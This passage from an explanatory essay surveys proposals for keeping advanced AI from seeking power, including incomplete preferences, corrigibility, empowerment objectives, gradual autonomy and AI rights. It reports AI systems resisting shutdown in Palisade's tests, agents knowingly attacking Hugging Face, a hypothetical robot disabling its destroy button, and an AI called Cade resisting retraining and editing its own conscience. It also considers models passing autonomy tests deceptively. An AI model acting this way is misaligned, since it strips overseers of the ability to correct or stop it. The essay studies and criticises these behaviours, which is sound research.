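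The other theorem shows that more patient agents would give up more to prevent a shutdown. A useful agent should prefer discovering 101 facts tomorrow to discovering 50 today. But then it would also give up today's 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from discovering tomorrow's 101. So having to give something up to tamper won't reliably deter patient agents.

These results assume that the agent has no objection to tampering in itself. Thornley accepts that training might instil one, but he doubts that people could be confident it would hold. He looks for a solution in relaxing another of his assumptions, that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes.

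### Preferences with gaps

A person may have no preference between a career in music and one in law, and still have none if the law firm offers another hundred pounds a year. If they were exactly indifferent, the extra money would make them prefer law. Philosophers call this lack of preference a *preferential gap*, and call preferences with such gaps *incomplete*.

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If a shutdown came on Tuesday, the antibiotic agent would prefer to have tested nine molecules by then rather than eight. But it would have no preference between a run that ended on Monday and one that ended on Tuesday, however many molecules it tested in each.

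Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the staff will switch the agent off tonight. The agent could cut that chance to 10 percent by blocking them, but it would then have time for one fewer test today.

| | Tests if it stops tonight | Tests if it runs until tomorrow night | Average number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 5 | 9 | 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 9 = 5.4 |
| Block the staff | 4 | 8 | 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.6 |

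An agent that maximised the average would block the staff. Thornley's agent instead compares the options separately for each length of run. It leaves the switch alone because that gives it one more test than blocking the staff would, whether it stops tonight or tomorrow.

Thorstad's main objection is that this makes agents less useful. He discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents could press a button to make the game longer. Cullen and colleagues wanted them to show no preference for longer or shorter games, and measured this by

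Neutrality = −Σ P(length) × log₂ P(length),

which is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths half the time. The agents scored close to the maximum, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for whatever length of game they chose. But suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100. An ordinary agent would always extend the game and collect 100, whereas a neutral agent would extend it half the time and collect 50.5 on average.

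This is a drawback when people would be happy for the agent to continue. They could avoid much of it by deciding themselves how long the agent runs. A worse problem is that the agent ignores how its actions affect its chance of being shut down. Thorstad compares it to a man who reasons that he should not pay his taxes because, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off with the money. He forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent might steal computers even though the theft would lead people to shut it down. It would then let them do so.

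John Wentworth and David Lorell object that incomplete preferences make agents accept bad deals. Suppose an agent will discover four facts in a short run. It has no preference between that and a long run with five facts, so it may agree to swap. It also has no preference between the long run and a short run with three facts, so it may swap again. It ends up with three facts in a short run when it could have kept four. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* denies that such agents must lose out, since an agent could remember that it gave up a short run with four facts and refuse a short run with three.

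In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader raised a different worry, that an agent with no preference about its button might still adopt a plan that ensured the button was pressed, or that it wasn't, and then stop the operators from changing the outcome. Thornley's agent wouldn't give up even one test to do this, but its lack of preference wouldn't prevent it from doing so if it had to give up nothing.

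*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the off-switch game. People send the AI their preferences along with an instruction to shut down or carry on, and the AI can follow the instruction or override it. One requirement is that the AI's preferences about its work and its preferences about shutdown do not depend on each other. Utilities are *non-Archimedean* when no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. If an agent valued obeying a shutdown instruction this way, no number of antibiotics would be worth disobeying it.

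### Trained character

AI companies mostly try to train their systems to have a good character. Unlike limits on the agent's options, this could work even against a desire for power for its own sake, by removing that desire or never producing it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude not to seek power in unauthorised ways or undermine its legitimate overseers' ability to correct, retrain or shut it down. Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it may not resist by lying, committing sabotage or escaping to other computers. Anthropic wants this commitment to hold even if Claude is convinced that resisting would be right, because people can't yet verify whether an AI's values and judgment deserve that much trust. In the December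 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models not to adopt goals of their own beyond what their instructions imply, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown, or accumulating computing power or login details.

A written rule helps only if training makes the system follow it. Thornley gives two reasons for doubt. A system trained not to block its off switch might learn to avoid only the methods it met in training. It could still build a decoy switch, hide behaviour that people would dislike, or talk them out of using the real switch. Its aversion to blocking the switch might also be too weak, lasting throughout training but giving way when the system found an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goals.

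Thorstad thinks Thornley makes the task look harder than it is. A person who has learned not to steal doesn't need to be taught separately not to steal albino snakes, and language models also apply what they learn about theft to new cases. Developers would need to train a special aversion to every kind of tampering only if their systems were otherwise ready to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. This is a fair answer to the worry about unfamiliar methods. It is a weaker answer to the worry that the aversion won't be strong enough, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that their actions were unethical and still carried them out.

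Palisade's shutdown tests suggest that one developer's success in training a model to obey may not carry over to another developer's models. According to Thorstad, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 percent of the time when they were not instructed to allow it. With the instruction, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4.

### Who controls an obedient AI

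If these methods worked perfectly, an AI system would never resist the people in charge of it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that this creates its own danger. A system better than people at virtually all intellectual work might take over if it were misaligned, but an aligned one would give its controllers more power than any existing technology could. They might use that power to seize control secretly or to manipulate whole populations. If many people had access to such systems, any of those people could try. A misaligned system is less useful to a would-be dictator because he couldn't rely on it to carry out his plans.

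Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung treat this as a trade-off that depends on circumstances. Suppose that making AI systems obedient would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 10 percent to 2 percent but raise the chance that people use them to take over from 1 percent to 6 percent. If we simply add the two risks, the total falls from 11 to 8 percent. In a country with weak courts and a single AI company, the risk from people might instead rise to 12 percent, bringing the total to 14 percent.

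The methods differ in how much they help a would-be dictator. A short horizon or a penalty on gaining power limits what an agent will do for anyone, at least until its controllers remove that limit. Corrigibility and incomplete preferences don't limit what the agent will do for the people who can shut it down. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some forms of alignment could in principle avoid making misuse more likely, but that many current techniques probably do make it more likely.

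Anthropic's constitution tries to reduce both dangers by distinguishing refusal from resistance. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately, but to let its legitimate overseers retrain it or shut it down. If a manager ordered the antibiotic agent to design a deadly bacterium, an agent trained this way would refuse, but would not sabotage the laboratory to stop someone else from doing the work.

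But whoever can retrain the agent can also train it to stop refusing, so the refusal protects the public only if other people can prevent the controllers from retraining the agent for their own ends. For this reason, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think technical alignment work is not enough and good governance is essential. If an AI obeys a few people who answer to nobody, those people dominate everyone else by Pettit's standard, even if the AI itself seeks little power.

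## Accepting power in artificial minds and directing its use

An AI with no interest in power can still make the people who control it very powerful. Some writers therefore don't try to keep AI systems weak or obedient. They expect advanced systems to have a lot of power to act, and want to give them either the aim of making people more capable or a position so secure that they have no reason to fight for a better one.

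### Helping people until they no longer need help

*Reciprocal power* can mean that people keep as much control over an AI as it has over them. In a more ambitious version, an aligned superintelligence should increase people's capacity to govern themselves until they no longer need the superintelligence. This version builds on Kaufmann's reading of the will to power as self-overcoming. On this view, people's dependence on the AI is a failure even if the AI serves them well.

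Suppose an AI divides irrigation water among the farms in a valley. It could do this perfectly for fifty years, but by then nobody in the valley would know how to do it. An AI that aimed for reciprocal power would teach the farmers to measure the flow, set rules and settle disputes, and then leave.

The proposed test for when the AI would leave comes from the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources without private ownership or state control. The conditions she found for success include clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that users help make, monitoring, and penalties that start small and grow with repeated offences. The AI would look for these conditions rather than for altruism, which is hard to measure and easy to fake. It would withdraw once enough communities governed themselves for the wider system to stay stable.

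A trial would be better evidence of whether a community meets Ostrom's conditions than the opinion of either the AI or the farmers. An AI that judged this itself would decide how long its own power lasts, and if it overestimated its usefulness, it could always find a badly run valley to justify keeping that power. The farmers may keep the AI in charge because it is convenient. In a trial, the AI could stop allocating water for one dry season while outsiders checked how the farmers coped. But an AI that was protecting the valley from a hostile superintelligence couldn't safely stop for a season, and Ostrom's conditions don't cover whether a well-run community can defend itself.

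It is also unclear why a mind would keep this aim. If it were a final goal, the AI would have the usual reason to protect it, but also a reason to resist being switched off before the work was done. If it were only a means to something else, the AI would drop it when people's independence stopped being useful. Competition would probably work against the aim too, because a company that rents out the water-sharing AI earns nothing from a valley that has learned to do without it. The proposal also doesn't explain how to train a superintelligence to have this aim.

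### Putting a number on people's power

Training a system to increase people's power requires some way to measure it. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, which is the amount of information an agent's actions can carry into its future:

Empowerment = max I(A; S).

Here A is the agent's action, S is what its sensors register afterwards, and I is the mutual information between them, or how much someone could learn about A from S. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that this maximum only scores the situation and doesn't predict what the agent will do. *Empowerment* (2013) describes the agent's actions and sensors as the two ends of a communication channel, and the measure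 as the channel's capacity.

According to *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), when each action has a certain outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce. A woman in a corridor with four unlocked doors, each leading to a different room, can reach four states and has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If someone locks two of the doors, she has 1 bit. If the lights then fail and she goes through the wrong door one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits, because the room she ends up in is a less reliable sign of the one she chose.

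Unlike Turner's POWER, this measure needs no reward functions, but it doesn't measure whether people can get what they want. A robot that maximised a customer's empowerment would offer her as many options as possible, even if she couldn't find the one she wanted.

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, count the goals a person could actually attain. Their robot doesn't try to find out what anyone wants, as the robot in the off-switch game does. It considers everything a person might want, and for each possible goal *g* it estimates the probability V(g) that the person would attain it, allowing for their mistakes and for what other people are likely to do. The person's power is then

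W = log₂ Σ V(g)².

Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit, while someone who can choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, has log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits. Squaring the probabilities makes the robot prefer to give people reliable options.

To add up the power of different people, the robot uses a formula that, slightly simplified, is

U = −Σ 2^(−W).

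This gives most weight to those with the least power. If two people have 1 bit each, U is −0.5 − 0.5 = −1. If the robot took away one person's last choice and gave the other 1,024 options, or 10 bits, U would fall to about −1.001, so the robot wouldn't do it. Heitzig and Potham compare this protection to a minimal individual right.

However, the protection fails in larger groups. With three people who have 1 bit each, U is −1.5. Taking one person's last choice and giving each of the others 10 bits would raise U to about −1.002, so the robot would go ahead. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) gives a general rule. If the formula uses 2^(−ξW), where a larger ξ means a stronger aversion to inequality, a person's last choice is safe against gains by up to 2^ξ − 1 other people. To protect one person against gains by eight billion others, ξ would have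 to be about 33, and a robot with that setting would give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power.

The robot also adds up people's future power, giving less weight to later moments. It tends to choose actions that score well but doesn't always take the top one, because the measure probably misses something important about power and maximizing it could be harmful.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door kept a person from reaching a green square. The robot wasn't told that the person wanted to go there, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour in a simple case with one person, where almost anything the person might want was behind the same door.

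### What a robot that empowers people would do

Heitzig and Potham also worked out how their robot would behave in several situations. It would limit the number of options it offered. If a customer is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular wrong one, the robot would offer her about 19. That would give her about 2.4 bits, whereas 100 options would give her about 1.5 because she would make so many mistakes. But even with 19 options, she would get what she wanted only about half the time, and many people would prefer a shorter menu.

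The robot would sometimes ask for confirmation before obeying. In one example, a person makes a mistake one time in ten, and delay slightly reduces the value of success. The robot asks for confirmation once, because that scores 0.964, compared with 0.89 for obeying immediately and 0.958 for asking twice.

Its attitude to its own survival is more worrying. Suppose the robot could disable its pause button or its destroy button. It would usually leave the pause button working, because people would lose its help only for a while, but disable the destroy button, because they would lose its help for good. If people relied on it heavily enough, it might disable the pause button too. The robot would be reasoning like the coffee robot, though with a kinder goal, and would fall short of corrigibility. An AI that decided how much power each person had, and that nobody could destroy, would dominate people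 by Pettit's standard even if it gave everyone more choices.

The robot might also gain power faster than the people it was helping, for example by making discoveries that only it could understand. And it might mislead people about one another if false beliefs helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham reply that it is unclear whether such effects are bad, since they occur only when they increase human power as the robot measures it, but this reply is weak if the measure is wrong. To reduce people's dependence on the robot, they suggest making it assume a small probability that it will start acting at random or even against people. It would then have a reason to teach the farmers to manage the water themselves, and engineers could test the aim of reciprocal power in this form. They also call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

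### People the assistant isn't helping

Most earlier work on empowerment as an aim for AI considered one assistant and one person. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. It placed a user, a bystander and an AI assistant on grids of 25 squares with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer where the user was going and help them get there. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence over what happened than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row covers 100 layouts.

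| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stopped on the goal itself. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to reach that corner. A random assistant would sometimes have freed the bystander by accident, so some of the losses in the table are failures to help.

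The last row has the largest difference. The assistant that inferred goals froze the bystander whenever they moved near the user, perhaps because it treated their movements as interference. The other assistant calculated the user's prospects as if the bystander moved at random, so it had already allowed for the interference and gained less by preventing it. The bystander's protection was fragile because it depended on this method of calculation.

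Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 52 percent of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment, and in the rest it made no significant difference. But the user did noticeably worse. Someone has to decide how much each person's power counts, and a company that sells assistants has a reason to favour the customer. This conflict of interest probably exists outside the experiment too, though the percentages don't carry over to real life because the grids are tiny and the assistants looked only three steps ahead.

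### Loosening control step by step

Another way to avoid a struggle is to give AI systems some power over themselves. Mossakowski and Grass propose *autonomy-supporting parenting*, which starts with strong guidance and gradually lets the AI make more of its own decisions, beginning in limited areas. Developers would settle disagreements through discussion where they could and aim for values the AI holds as its own. They might include the AI's preferences in its training rewards, negotiate its constitution with it, and discuss updates with it before making them.

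Mossakowski and Grass mainly argue that control has to work forever, while a single failure could be catastrophic. If developers loosen control early, the first failures happen when systems are weak and people can still recover. They also expect a tightly controlled superhuman AI to rebel. They reject philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's view that humanity's best option might be to surrender first. They think people can show their willingness to cooperate in other ways.

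They give one real example, an AI system called Cade, built on Anthropic's Claude, which wrote to them after they published an early version of their paper. At first Cade's operator had to approve everything it did outside its own files. Over about three months, the operator negotiated each step with Cade and let it send emails, write and contact people on its own. The operator also moved from approving Cade's actions to checking the results.

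Cade also keeps a record of times when its training pulled it away from positions it had stated. It noticed and resisted the pull in one case out of seven. Mossakowski and Grass see this record as a possible measure of a strong self, but a developer who had trained a system to accept correction would be alarmed if the system's score rose. Cade also reported cutting more than 500 lines from the part of itself that acts as its conscience. The evidence comes mostly from what Cade and its operator told Mossakowski and Grass, and a system that sends emails can do little serious damage. The case therefore shows that developers can loosen control gradually, but not that doing so is safe with a superhuman system.

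The comparison with children is weakest where a system might behave well to win more freedom. Suppose 80 percent of systems share their developers' values and always pass the tests for more autonomy. If the tests catch half of the others, a system that passes has a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89, of sharing those values. If the others understand the tests well enough to pass every time, the probability stays at 0.8 however many stages there are. Teenagers can deceive their parents in the same way, but they won't grow up to be stronger than everyone else combined. Mossakowski and Grass accept that their approach involves considerable risks, including that a mature AI's own values might not suit people. They think permanent control is riskier, but they give no way to estimate either risk.

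### Rights that make peace worth keeping

A system might also accept limits on its power if the law protected what it had. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that under current law, people and advanced AI systems are in a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

Suppose peace is worth 60 to each side and war is worth 20. A side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 80 and leaves the opponent with 0. The AI then prefers to attack whether it expects people to keep the peace (80 rather than 60) or to attack (20 rather than 0). People can reason the same way, so both sides attack and each gets 20.

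Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades, which would give both sides a reason to keep the peace. If each year of trade were worth 10 to each side, and each side valued the next year at 0.9 times the current one, trade would be worth 100 in total. Peace would then be worth 160 to each side, while attacking a peaceful partner would still bring only 80.

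An earlier abstract of *AI Rights for Human Safety* adds that a right not to suffer needless harm, like the rights some animals have, would have little effect. That seems correct in this example because such a right wouldn't bring the 100 from trade.

Rights would not guarantee peace. If the AI expected people to attack, it would still attack too, since that would be worth 20 to it and keeping the peace would be worth 0. With these figures, it keeps the peace if it thinks people are more than 20 percent likely to keep it. If the AI became strong enough for conquest to be worth 200, a peace worth 160 would no longer deter it. The argument also assumes that the AI cares about what it could do with property. When Zhou and Ackerman offered language models outcomes that the models had ranked highly, the models didn't work any harder, so payment might do little to motivate present systems.

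*Against Coercion* (2026) goes further and proposes that AI systems should own their weights and the computing power they run on, and that no one should be able to take either away. It argues that a superintelligence whose existence was secure would find a violent takeover inefficient. One objection is that the superintelligence might keep to the agreement only at first. The paper replies that AI systems would also need protection from one another. This gives them a reason to keep some agreement, but that agreement might leave people out.

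### Whether people could take the rights back

An AI that could own property might use it against people. It could buy processors, pay for lawyers and lobbyists, and hire people to do what it couldn't do itself. Suppose rights cut the chance that an AI attacks from 10 percent to 4 percent, but its wealth raises the chance that an attack succeeds from 20 percent to 60 percent. The chance of a successful attack would rise from 2 percent to 2.4 percent.

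People might respond by making the rights easy to withdraw. But an AI that could lose everything whenever its owner chose would have little reason to count on future trade, so the rights would no longer encourage peace. A firmer commitment makes the rights a better incentive but makes mistakes harder to correct. This is the most serious difficulty with the proposal and a reason to begin with limited rights. For example, the antibiotic agent might earn a small budget for research of its own choosing, which a court could freeze but the company could not.

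Critics also worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that human rights often conflict and courts have ways of balancing them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) adds that people can take an AI offline for a while without permanently harming it. This is a good answer for a pause, since the law already lets police arrest someone before a trial, and an AI could have its hearing after the pause. It is less helpful if the hearing finds that the system needs retraining, which an AI that wants to keep its goals could regard as worse than a long pause. It also assumes that people could still enforce the court's decision.

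### Whether people want too much control themselves

Under all these proposals, people decide, at least at first, how much power AI systems should have. In the essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Carlsmith asks whether people's own wish to control the future deserves the criticism they direct at AI.

Some writers on AI risk want a great deal of control. The blogger Scott Alexander argued that competition rewards whoever sacrifices other values for power, and that the only way out is to put a "Gardener" in charge of the universe to promote human values. He recognised that this risked producing a Stalin. Yudkowsky thinks someone may have to use AI to stop everyone else from building AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all the world's graphics processors, which he says would take slightly more power than is needed. Carlsmith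 asks what else a person with that much power could do.

People who fear a paperclip-making AI call it greedy and ruthless because it wants to use the whole universe for its own purposes. But Yudkowsky also hopes to fill the galaxies with what he values, conscious life that looks around with wonder. In a simplified version of his picture, all capable agents want power by default, and the AI's only fault is that it wants the wrong thing. Carlsmith thinks this leaves out much of what people have learned from living under dictators. People have come to distrust anyone who seeks unlimited power, even for a good cause, and have developed individual rights and checks and balances in response.

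Carlsmith supports this point with another of Yudkowsky's ideas, that human value is *fragile*. Two goals can lead to similar actions in everyday life but very different outcomes when someone pursues them without limit. For example, Yudkowsky thinks a future in which people never got bored and repeated one perfect experience forever would have lost nearly everything of value. But Carlsmith has friends who would be content with that future. If a small difference in values is enough to make an AI's future worthless, it might also make the future his friends would choose worthless, at least by Yudkowsky's standards.

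Taken to its conclusion, this reasoning implies that people should trust nobody else with the future, or even themselves tomorrow, since a book they read tonight might change their values a little. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion or attribute it to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maker. But if human values can differ without disaster, the values of some AI systems might also be able to differ from ours without disaster. How much they could differ is uncertain, because people have similar bodies and brains and an AI may have neither.

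The criticism is strongest against plans to give one group, or one AI, permanent control so that the right values win. It has less force against an ordinary off switch. The farmers who want to be able to stop the AI that shares out their water aren't seeking power beyond that. Carlsmith himself distinguishes someone who would accept power if it had no downside, ethical or otherwise, from someone who is trying to become a dictator.

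An off switch could still wrong an AI whose interests matter morally. A company that can retrain such a mind whenever it likes would dominate it by Pettit's standard, even if the company treated it kindly. Mossakowski and Grass think people should give AI systems more protection as the signs of a developing personality become clearer. Until then, an off switch is easier to justify if the people who hold it must answer to courts and voters, because they could misuse it.
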